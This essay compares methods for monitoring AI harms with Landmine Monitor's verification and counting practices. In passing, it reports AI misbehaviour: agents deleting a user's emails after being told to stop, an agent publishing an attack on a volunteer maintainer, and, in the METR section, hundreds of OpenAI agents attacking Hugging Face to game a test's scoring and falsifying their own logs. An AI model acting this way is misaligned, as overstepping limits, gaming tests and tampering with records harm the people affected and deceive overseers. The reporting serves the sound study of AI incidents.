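The OECD's software receives only news events that its commercial supplier has tagged with a concept related to AI, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, processes a summary of each event and removes events that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then classifies the rest.

The same models then classify each article about an event, this time from the article's text. If the articles get different labels, the event takes the most common one. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. This corrects some mistakes in the summaries, but articles that agree may not be independent sources, because news outlets often repeat one another's stories.

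Another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different outlets to write a title and summary and fill in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini judges whether any of them describes the same event. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes at each step.

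The OECD estimates that the software analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps around ten. On the same page, it also gives an average of thirty incidents and hazards a day, without explaining the difference.

The software runs every day on events one to four days old, when most coverage appears. The OECD warns that an article published later is likely to be listed as a separate event. This is a drawback for anyone following a serious case, because the most informative article may be an investigation published months later. The software also writes each summary only once, when it adds the event, so the summary is based on early coverage.

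### Collecting posts from users

For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, collected posts on X in which people described their own experiences with AI. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developers or users intend, and for related behaviour, such as an AI agent openly ignoring an instruction. Users may post screenshots of incidents that reporters seldom cover, such as a coding tool deleting someone's files.

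The search ran from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and collected 3,391,950 posts. Each post had to mention AI and contain either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock, surprise or fear. It also had to include an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation, so that there was some evidence to examine.

A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, then discarded most of the irrelevant posts and kept 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these posts and their images and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. The researchers told it to choose the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error if in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. Many described the same event, so the researchers merged duplicates with software and checked fourteen widely shared cases by hand. This left 698 incidents, about one for every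 4,900 posts collected.

Nearly three-quarters of these incidents scored only 5, which means that the post had clear evidence, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. None scored 9 and only one scored 8. In that incident, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected a change it had offered. The volunteer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, so this case had much better evidence than a single screenshot.

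To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then ran nine language models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' consensus, with an agreement of 0.77.

This result is encouraging, but it does not show that the model judges better than the experts. The consensus was usually the average of their two scores, which is steadier than either expert's score and so easier to match. The researchers chose the 52 posts partly to include an example of each behaviour they had found, but they would have needed a random sample of the 698 incidents to estimate how many were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored some posts about itself.

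A good score also cannot prove that a screenshot is genuine. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible claims, and they consider shared chat links impossible to fake. For some uses of the data, they suggest contacting the people who posted as a further check. Even in a genuine transcript, the AI system may have misunderstood an instruction rather than pursued a different goal. The researchers accept that it is difficult to tell which happened in any single incident.

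Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold. AI systems may have been scheming more often. But companies released several new AI agents during those months, and the researchers acknowledge that wider use of agents or a change in what people chose to post could also explain the increase.

The method found events that the news-based databases had missed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AIID contained only a small fraction of their incidents. The method can also be faster. In one of their cases, an agent kept deleting a user's emails after she had told it to stop. The AIID lists what appears to be the same event, dated 23 February 2026, but its editors added it no earlier than May.

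### What these methods miss

Journalists choose stories that will interest their readers. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect this to favour events that are new or emotional, involve a person readers can identify with, or cause serious and measurable harm. Atherton and McGregor say the AIID probably has too many incidents from wealthy countries and well-known companies, and too few that affect marginalised groups or occur in ordinary administration. Journalists may cover a wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match but not a benefits office that wrongly delays a few hundred payments, even if the delays do more harm in total.

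Slow harms are difficult to record even when journalists cover them. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. The harm had no obvious end either, since many children went into foster care and families were left with severe financial problems. An editor has to give the scandal a single date and decide whether it is one incident or one for each family. The OECD's software is even less suited to such cases because it looks for coverage within a few days of an event.

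Some harms may be visible only across a large population. A recommendation system could make misinformation slightly more common for millions of people without noticeably harming any one of them. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AIID included harms to society as a whole, but that these were perhaps the hardest to analyse. Under the 2026 guide, if a source reports only a general risk or a statistical disparity, with no identifiable events, editors file it as an "issue" rather than an incident. This keeps the list of incidents clear, but anyone who studies only that list will miss the most widespread effects.

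Language is a further obstacle. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to search local outlets and use non-English terms when feasible, but a small team can do this for only a few countries at a time. The OECD's software takes account of an outlet's prominence in its own country when picking articles to summarise. This may improve descriptions of events in smaller countries, but it cannot add events the news service never detected.

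Companies can keep many incidents private. Shaffer Shane and colleagues mention a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business after an internal AI coding tool reportedly deleted and recreated part of a system. The full details are not public. Customers could see that a service had stopped working, but not that an AI tool was involved. If a similar mistake affected only the company's own staff, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Confidentiality rules often prevent professional developers from posting screenshots from work. Posts on X also come disproportionately from people who work in technology, so they provide little evidence about AI in hospitals, schools or government offices.

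### Who could play the part of local researchers

Journalists and users of X often learn about AI harms early, but so do courts, clinics, unions, consumer organisations and victims' groups, all of which could give a monitor some of what the Monitor got from its researchers.

Courts already document some AI harms, for example in the cases of lawyers punished for invented citations. A court can establish who was responsible, and it can order a company to hand over documents, which an NGO cannot do. Paeth and colleagues mention the Database of AI Litigation, which specialises in court cases, and the OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, so court records will mostly cover harms serious enough for somebody to sue.

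Specialists can also document one type of harm more thoroughly than a general database can. The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, for example, covers synthetic media about politics. Its editors can learn how to recognise such material and where to look for it, much as the Monitor's researchers did in their own countries.

Clinics would often know about a medical harm long before it appeared in an incident database. One AIID entry concerns a patient who had a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, allegedly in part because of an AI-enabled navigation system. The AIID's editors added it about three years later. The surgical team might not have suspected the software, but they could have reported the stroke and the equipment they were using. British patients can already report suspected reactions to medicines through the Yellow Card scheme. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their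 own data to these reports, which are useful in large numbers even though nobody can be sure each one is right.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that the United States combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Citizen reporting would let people describe harms directly, without having to interest a journalist. Many of their reports would be mistaken or trivial, so someone would have to sort them.

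Unions and consumer organisations could find patterns that no single person would notice. Recent AIID entries include allegations that Meta's AI-assisted layoffs fell disproportionately on employees on protected leave, and that pricing software helped Californian petrol stations coordinate higher prices. A union can ask hundreds of laid-off members whether they were on leave, and a consumer organisation can compare prices across a city. Victims' groups could help with harms that develop slowly, because they stay in touch with their members for years after news coverage ends.

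All these groups would face the problem that people harmed by AI may not know an AI system was involved. The Monitor's researchers seldom had this problem, because people usually know when an explosion has injured them, even if they do not know who laid the mine. In another recent AIID entry, the company Eightfold AI allegedly scored job applicants in secret. A rejected applicant who did not know about the scoring could not have reported it to a union, a database or anyone else.

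## How claims are checked and corrected

When a monitor receives a claim about a mine or an AI system, its staff need to establish whether the event happened, whether the weapon or AI system played a part, and who was responsible. They also have to tell readers how sure they are of each answer, because one can be certain while another is unknown. For example, a villager's wound may leave no doubt that something exploded, even if nobody nearby can say whether it was a mine or an old shell, or which army left it.

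Responsibility is usually the hardest of these to establish with mines, while a monitor of AI harms may not even be able to tell whether an AI system was involved.

### The right of reply

Landmine Monitor's researchers compare what different sources tell them. Before the Monitor names a government as a possible mine user, it writes to that government for comment. According to Wareham's chapter for Borrie and Martin Randin, the editors add the reply to the country's entry if it arrives before the print deadline, and otherwise post it in full on the Monitor's website under "Comments Received".

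Posting a government's late reply in full is a sensible rule. The report comes out once a year, and a foreign ministry may need weeks to get facts from its army, so a slow but honest government might otherwise wait a year for its reply to appear. The rule also makes it hard to complain that the editors quoted the reply selectively. However, readers who have only the printed report may never learn that the government answered.

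Governments' replies to allegations vary widely in how much they prove. Angolan officials repeatedly admitted that their forces were still laying mines, which confirmed the allegations. Sudan responded by describing how it was teaching its soldiers about the ban, but some of those soldiers could still have laid mines. Burundi several times invited outsiders to investigate. An invitation is better evidence than a bare denial because a guilty government would risk exposure by making one, but someone still has to carry out the investigation.

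Some governments told the Monitor facts that outsiders had not suspected. In 2000, Australia said it had made antipersonnel mines until the early 1980s, though nobody had previously considered it a producer.

Questions can also expose an honest mistake. Ecuador had declared that it would keep 170,344 mines for training. The ICBL raised this at a meeting in May 2000, other governments followed up, and an Ecuadorian delegate then told the campaign that the number was an error. In August, Ecuador reported that 170,344 was its whole stockpile. It had already handed over 154,344 mines for destruction and would keep 16,000, which it later reduced to 3,970. Wareham presents this as a clear case of the Monitor influencing a state. But if the delegate was right, the drop from 170,344 to 16,000 corrected a reporting error, and only the later cut of about 12,000 was a change of policy.

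AI incident databases give the accused much less chance to respond. Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID) work from published sources, so they usually include a company's side only if a journalist asked for it. They can't contact an anonymous fraudster, but many entries name a company, and writing to it might reveal facts that no reporter had, such as which version of a product a customer was using.

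### Nigeria's stockpile

The Monitor noticed mines in photographs of the Lagos depot fire. Nigeria's army had said its stockpile of mines no longer existed, so the Monitor had to work out how much the photographs proved about it.

The press also reported that an antipersonnel mine had injured a person the day after the fire. These reports alone would have been weak evidence, because the fire had set off many explosives and a witness could easily have mistaken other ammunition for a mine. The photographs were stronger evidence because a specialist can often recognise a mine by its shape.

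All this was strong evidence that the depot had held antipersonnel mines. It did not show how many Nigeria had, whether there were more elsewhere, or whether the army had lied rather than, say, lost track of some crates. Only the government could answer those questions. In 2004 it declared 3,364 mines of a type called Dimbat. The photographs could not confirm that number, so readers had to take the government's word for it. Nor could readers tell why the army's account in 2001 had been wrong.

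### Degrees of certainty

The Monitor stated how strong its evidence was, so it could publish an allegation without claiming to have proved it. Wareham writes that from 1999 to 2005 the Monitor found no "definitive" evidence that any state party had used antipersonnel mines. It did report "serious" evidence against Uganda, which denied the charge, and it had "compelling" evidence that several governments had used mines after signing the treaty but before ratifying it.

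This is much better than having to either accuse a government outright or say nothing. But the words are ordinary English, so readers have to guess how much stronger "compelling" evidence is than "serious" evidence. A hurried reader could also take "no definitive evidence" to mean no evidence, when there was some evidence about Uganda.

The AIID marks unproven claims mainly with the word "alleged". As Paeth and colleagues explained in 2024, it defined an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The word lets editors record an event before a court or regulator has ruled on it, which may take years, but it does not show which part of the claim is in doubt. In the AIID's entry on the patient who had a stroke during sinus surgery, hospital records can presumably establish the stroke and perhaps the use of the navigation system, so the doubt is mainly about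 whether the system contributed. In an entry about a screenshot of a chatbot, the conversation itself could be an invention, though if it took place, there may be no doubt that AI was involved.

Researchers have developed a more precise method that uses the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy to classify the technical causes of incidents in the database. Annotators mark each cause as known or only potential, and save the passage they relied on and their reasoning so that others can revise the label when new facts emerge. By 2024 they had classified 188 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents. The taxonomy deals with technical causes, but editors could use the same two labels for whether the harm occurred and who was responsible.

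### Preserving digital evidence

The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations is a common standard for evidence that human rights investigators find online. The UN's human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first released it in 2020. It is non-binding guidance meant to make material from the internet good enough for a court to use.

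Under the protocol, an investigator who finds a relevant post saves its web address, the page's source code, an image of the full page, and any photographs or videos with their metadata, such as the time of recording. The investigator also saves the context, including comments and the account name, and notes who collected the material and when. Software then calculates a hash, a short string of characters that will come out different if anyone alters the file. One copy stays untouched in secure storage while analysts work on others, and a log records everyone who handles the material.

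A carefully stored video can still be false, so the protocol has investigators authenticate an item in three ways. They look into its source, including who first posted it and whether that person was in a position to know. They examine the file for signs of editing. They also compare the content with other evidence, for example by matching a hill or building in a video with satellite images of the claimed location.

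AIID editors already do some of this when they save the original news story. The protocol is harder to apply to a chatbot conversation, which has no hill or building to match. If a user posts a screenshot, a hash can show that nobody has changed the image since the editor saved it, but not that the chatbot produced those words. Asking the chatbot the same question again proves little, because it may answer differently and the company may have updated it. The best confirmation would usually be the company's record of the conversation, which outsiders rarely see.

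### Whether AI was involved

A letter rejecting a claim for benefits might look exactly the same whether an algorithm or a clerk made the decision, whereas a mine usually leaves fragments, a crater and a recognisable kind of wound.

Even when everyone agrees that an office used AI, it can be hard to establish that the AI caused the harm. AIID editors have to judge whether the harm would have happened anyway, but Paeth and colleagues point out that this may be impossible to know because nobody can rerun the event. They also distinguish facts that an editor cannot get from facts that nobody can get. If a company knows which model it was running but keeps quiet, a court could order it to answer. An order will not help if the company never logged the system's inputs and outputs, or if somebody destroyed the logs. Customers can also adapt a general-purpose model or connect it to other software,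 so its developer may not know how it was set up when it failed. A law requiring companies to report every incident would therefore leave some of these gaps.

When a system fails repeatedly, investigators and journalists may describe the failures as a group, without the technical details that distinguish one from another. One AIID entry, for example, covers an American regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. A pattern like that is a good reason to suspect the system, but it does not establish that Autopilot caused any particular crash.

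Long-running events are also difficult to check. The AIID has entries on Russian disinformation campaigns that used AI, which journalists often described as one continuing story across several countries and platforms. It also has an entry on a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. An analyst can examine one video for signs of manipulation, and the accused can deny having made it. A claim about a campaign that went on for months is much harder to examine or answer.

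Sometimes it is unclear whether anyone was harmed. According to another entry, YouTube's recommendation system showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted that the election was legitimate. An outsider might measure that difference accurately and still not know whether it harmed those viewers. Paeth and colleagues think it was a danger to society because they assume that online political polarisation is itself a harm. Someone who rejects that assumption could accept the figures and still deny that an incident occurred.

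Who is responsible for a harm is a separate question. Many deepfakes involve no technical failure, because the software did what its user asked. Naming only the developer in an entry would then be misleading, but an entry that left the developer out might omit a company that could have refused the request. The AIID has separate fields for who built a system and who used it, which helps if the editors can identify them.

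### A divorce appeal in Nebraska

In *Prososki v. Regan* (2026), the Nebraska Supreme Court dealt with invented citations without having to decide whether AI had produced them. A husband's lawyer had filed a brief in a divorce appeal that cited nonexistent cases and quoted passages that were not in the real ones. For example, the brief repeatedly relied on a decision called *Kennedy v. Kennedy*. An unpublished decision with that name existed, but it had a different citation and did not contain the passage the lawyer quoted.

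The lawyer denied using AI and blamed careless copying from Westlaw, a legal database, and a cracked laptop screen that he said led him to file the wrong draft. Careless copying could explain a wrong page number, but it is hard to see how it would produce a quotation that was not in the source. *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the court found his explanations "lack credibility". People can invent citations without a chatbot, and the judges called the material only "potentially AI-generated". They held that the existing rules on honesty and competence applied whether or not he had used AI. They struck out the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline.

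A database of AI cases cannot leave open whether AI was used as easily as a court can, because a case without AI would not belong in it. Legal AI Governance's tracker entry, *Prososki v. Regan*, lists the ruling under "AI (unspecified)" even though its summary records the lawyer's denial. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026), published on 20 March, the day of the ruling, included the court's "potentially" only in the text below the headline. An editor or software relying on the headline alone would have recorded AI use as fact when the court had left it undecided.

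The headline was apparently right. The court temporarily suspended the lawyer on 16 April, and he has since admitted using AI and called it a "grave error of judgment", according to Divorce.law, a legal marketing site that cites two local broadcasters. But the March ruling had not established that he had used AI. A better entry would have recorded in March that the court suspected AI use and the lawyer denied it, then added his admission with its date. Editors can make this kind of correction if they return to old entries. The OECD's software does not update its summaries, so it would probably have missed the admission or listed it as a new event.

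### Testing software against experts

A human editor might have noticed the missing "potentially", but people who classify incidents also disagree. Paeth and colleagues describe how the developers of CSET's taxonomy for the AIID kept revising their definitions, examples and questions to make annotators more consistent. This reduced disagreement but did not end it, partly because the annotators' cultural and personal backgrounds affected their judgement. Harms that nobody can observe directly were especially difficult to classify, because annotators often could not tell whether such a harm had definitely occurred or had only been possible.

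A language model can agree with experts and still be wrong about an event, which limits what anyone can learn by testing models against experts, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues did with scheming reports. The language model behind the MIT tracker, for example, could rate the severity of an accident exactly as an expert would and still be wrong because the news stories it used had the facts wrong.

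An error rate can also be acceptable for one purpose but not another. A researcher tracking whether medical incidents are becoming more common can tolerate some wrong labels, as long as the share of mistakes stays about the same from year to year. But high average accuracy doesn't help a company that the software wrongly links to a death.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Investigators can answer many more of these questions if a company opens its records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face that July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and joined them on contract.

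The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in late July and August. The company gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that its AI agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the reasoning that the models write out before they act. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, since the agents already had a way to produce the answers. In their written reasoning, agents wrongly assumed that the scoring software would check how they had reached an answer and disqualify them for cheating. Hugging Face might not have discovered this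 even after months of studying the break-in.

Some of the records were unreliable. Agents had tried to falsify the logs of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found that they had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. The Berkeley Protocol's hashes would not reveal this tampering, because it happened before anyone collected the files.

Repeated visits helped the investigators correct their own mistakes. After the first visit, they had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. After the second, they pointed out gaps, so the company supplied a fuller set of transcripts. They didn't learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. A small part of the agents' communication was still missing from the data.

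There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their software was particularly bad at telling attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories in their results. That made the results less detailed, but it was better than publishing a distinction the software could not make reliably.

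OpenAI had much more control over the published text than a government has over the Monitor's. A government that objects to a Monitor finding can have its letter published, but the finding stays as the editors wrote it. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, though the private version had more than a hundred. The authors paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the authors made changes in response.

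Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their findings. These statements are useful, but readers have to trust METR about them because nobody outside can compare the two versions.

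A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and thought the law should perhaps require this after serious incidents. That requirement would remove investigators' need to stay on good terms with the company. However, no such law existed in July 2026, and METR still had people inside OpenAI within weeks of the attack.

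The inquiry was also narrow, focusing on the week from 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not assess how the company had conducted its own investigation, whether its planned fixes would work, or whether the claims in OpenAI's separate report were accurate. They could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not what in their training had led them to do it.

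METR has since called for investigations into such causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR expects this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower inquiries could give the public the basic facts sooner.

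## What gets counted and what is missed

Once a monitor's staff accept that an event happened, they have to decide whether to count it and what to count it as. Landmine Monitor counts people, so a mine that injures four travellers adds four casualties to its total. AI databases count events, which can be any size. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that some entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) covered hundreds of instances of a harm and others only one. Both kinds of total depend on the counting rules as well as on the amount of harm.

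### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The AIID's definition covers alleged harm to people, property or the environment, and its editors count near misses as incidents. The OECD calls an event an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has directly or indirectly led to actual harm. The harm can be injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms a hazard.

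The OECD's definition of an incident includes violations of legal rights, so an AI company could cause one simply by breaching copyright. An AIID editor would want a source alleging that the breach had harmed somebody. The OECD's hazard category is also very broad. It includes both a car that nearly hits a pedestrian and a software weakness that nobody has yet exploited, though the AIID's editors would probably not count the weakness as an incident.

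Mengesha and colleagues offer a way to write narrow questions instead of another general definition. For each question, an analyst specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which events to count, and over what period. They adapted the format from one doctors use to frame questions about treatments. Because each question has its own inclusion rule, an event can count towards one answer and not another.

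The three approaches treat a near miss differently. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Waymo robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus and endangered children at the stop. If nobody was hurt, this would be an incident under the AIID's definition and a hazard under the OECD's. Mengesha and colleagues ask how many driverless-car events cause injury or property damage per million miles, so they would not count it. The miles the robotaxi drove that day would still go into the calculation and make driverless cars look very slightly safer. The event would count if an analyst asked instead how often driverless cars illegally pass a stopped school bus.

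All three rules are reasonable, but they make totals hard to compare. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor (OECD AIM) held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Leaving out the hazards removes near misses from the OECD's figure but not from the AIID's. Including them adds weaknesses and warnings that the AIID's editors would exclude. Someone would have to read the entries to make the two totals comparable.

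### The gaps the Monitor reports

The Monitor's counting rules also have a large effect on its figures. Landmine Monitor's *Casualties and Data Collection* (2009) counted people killed or injured by devices set off by a person or vehicle. It excluded remotely detonated bombs, people who died while making devices, and reports that gave only an estimated number of victims. In countries such as Iraq and India, where reports were especially hard to verify, it counted an improvised bomb only if someone had set it off by direct contact with a hand or foot. The 263 casualties it recorded in Iraq in 2008 are therefore not strictly comparable with the 992 in Afghanistan.

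The Monitor recorded 5,197 casualties worldwide that year and explained how incomplete the figure was. Of the 75 countries and areas with casualties, 28 had no formal system for collecting data, and the Monitor found most of the 1,408 casualties it recorded in them through the press. The other 47 had a system, but the data was complete in only four: Cambodia, Jordan, Kosovo and Tajikistan. Those four accounted for 306 casualties. The remaining 94% of the total came from places with incomplete data collection or none, up from 92% two years earlier.

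Of the total, 94% came from places where nobody could say how many casualties had gone unrecorded. That does not mean the Monitor missed 94% of casualties, because a country could have an incomplete system and still record most of its injuries. The Monitor also looked beyond official systems, and in 28 of the 47 places that had one, it found a total of 955 casualties that those systems had not recorded.

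Better information can make a problem seem to grow. In Myanmar, recorded casualties rose from 438 in 2007 to 721 in 2008, which Landmine Monitor attributed to access to information about military casualties. Worldwide, recorded casualties fell by 5%, but they fell by 11% when Myanmar was excluded from both years. Landmine Monitor also warned that worse data collection partly explained some apparent improvements, as in Burundi, Ethiopia and Namibia.

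A campaign against mines had reasons to leave these warnings out, since without them it could have presented Myanmar's increase as proof of a worsening crisis, or the decreases elsewhere as proof that the treaty was working. Because the Monitor published the explanations with the figures, a sceptical government can see which changes to distrust.

### Older estimates

The Monitor's researchers recorded more than 8,000 mine casualties a year from 1999 to 2003 and fewer than 5,500 a year in 2007 and 2008, though those totals are incomplete. Comparing these records is safer than relying on the common 1990s estimate that mines killed or injured 26,000 people a year, which Jerry White used in 1999. Measured against that estimate, the 5,197 casualties recorded for 2008 would be a fall of 80%. The researchers did contrast the two numbers, but they added that nobody could gauge the accuracy of the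 older one.

Landmine Monitor's *Mine Action* (2005) says that the famous estimates of 100 million or more mines in the ground "have been discredited". By then, mine-clearance organisations had mostly stopped estimating the number of mines and were trying to identify contaminated land instead.

Estimates of hazardous land could also be far too high. In 1999 and 2000, the estimate for Kosovo was 360 square kilometres, but clearance teams later found the true figure was closer to 37. A survey in Cambodia reported more than 4,500 square kilometres, and a later evaluation suggested only about 460 would need systematic clearance. Yet many people also feared that the Cambodian survey had missed mined areas. In Mozambique, later surveys removed more than 350 square kilometres from an estimate of over 560 but also found new mined areas. An overestimate of the total can therefore hide missed minefields,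 which still endanger the people living beside them.

### Casualties in 2025

The newest edition, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, came out on 24 November 2026. It records 6,929 casualties in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls this the highest annual total since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news story, reports that at least 1,955 people were killed and 4,930 injured. The remaining 44 are presumably people whose survival is unknown, a category the Monitor has long used. Common Dreams reports that 4,225 of the 165,724 casualties the Monitor recorded from 1999 to 2024 were in this category.

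UN News (2025) reported a total of 6,279 for 2024, so recorded casualties rose by about 10%. Syria accounted for at least 530 of the net worldwide rise of 650. Casualties there rose by more than half, to 1,602, as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government. Human Rights Watch emphasises new use and production of mines, which certainly added to casualties in some countries, but a co-author of the report told the Associated Press that returning residents were driving the figure in Syria. Casualties can rise without anyone laying more mines if more people walk on contaminated land.

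Myanmar had the most casualties of any country, with 1,891. Five months earlier, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) had given only 745, because the researchers then had data only from the UN children's agency UNICEF, rather than the several sources they normally use for Myanmar. The researchers explained this in a note, but a reader who looked only at the table would have thought that Syria had twice as many casualties as Myanmar.

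The same preliminary report gave 296 casualties for Nigeria, although the Nigerian government had declared 577 in its transparency report. The figures differ partly because the government's number matched a UN total that included people hurt in airstrikes and artillery fire, whom the Monitor does not count. These attacks made up a third of the incidents in the UN data. Removing a third of the casualties would leave about 385, a rough estimate because some incidents hurt more people than others. The Monitor's researchers had also used only one conflict database for Nigeria, and they called their figure a conservative minimum.

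In the preface to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines acknowledged that limited time, resources and sources had affected the report, and invited corrections from governments and others. The invitation is useful because officials who think a number is wrong know they can send a better one.

### Why an AI incident count rises

Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 incidents and hazards in OECD AIM earlier in 2026, and by late November it listed about 19,300. The AIID's numbering had passed 1,800 by then. AI systems may have become more harmful, but the totals would also rise if people used AI more, journalists covered it more, or maintainers loosened the inclusion rules.

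Driverless cars are a good example of how increased use can raise incident counts. Companies must report certain crashes to the American road-safety regulator, so the count does not depend on press coverage. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that driverless cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crash reports therefore nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

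The mileage for 2025 is an uncertain estimate, extrapolated from Waymo's published milestones and the average of two figures for its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The rate would be roughly 4.4 per million miles using only the lower share and about 7.5 using only the higher one. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the improvement is probably real.

Press coverage has a less obvious effect because an incident has to pass several stages before it reaches a database. Someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record to somebody who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues point out that biases at these stages multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all incidents get through each of the six stages. Fewer than 2% would then reach the database. If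 greater interest from journalists raised the share at one stage from 50% to 75%, the database would grow 50% faster with no change in harm.

Changes in method can have similar effects. The OECD has been reclassifying events from before November 2024 with its newer software, so its totals for past years can change too. At the AIID, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by the time of Mengesha and colleagues' paper, so one determined contributor could noticeably raise the count for a country or a type of harm.

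Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these influences for one serious harm. They asked in how many conversations in the United States each year a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them. The answer depended greatly on what they counted.

| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in OECD AIM | 8 | 77 |
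| Separate individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |

Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem reduced the 77 OECD entries to three cases. For the AIID entries, a language model estimated how many instances of harm each one covered, and the total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of these came from two entries. One concerned a statement by OpenAI about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, not how many the chatbot had failed.

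The estimated number of harmful responses rose by about 70%, but the number of relevant conversations tripled, so the share with harmful responses fell from 60% to about a third. The paper classifies this pattern as "mitigating", meaning that use is growing while harm per use is falling. A harm is "escalating" if both are growing, "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each use is more harmful, and "receding" if neither is growing.

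It would be a mistake to rely heavily on the millions in the table.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to every month of both years and to other companies' chatbots, so their estimate of relevant conversations changes only with the number of users. The failure rates came from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, which probably go worse than ordinary ones. The conclusion that each use became safer also depends on the assumption that other companies improved as much as OpenAI did. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "escalating" 10%, and no clear classification 32%.

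They sometimes declined to classify a trend, as with data breaches caused by AI-assisted attacks on large financial companies. Figures from the telecoms company Verizon showed that recorded breaches of all kinds at these companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The authors thought the fall was probably noise, partly because different organisations contribute data each year. No source gave the number of attacks that had used AI, so they labelled the trend unclassifiable. This is more useful than a confident guess because it shows regulators which data to ask for.

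### Estimating what the lists missed

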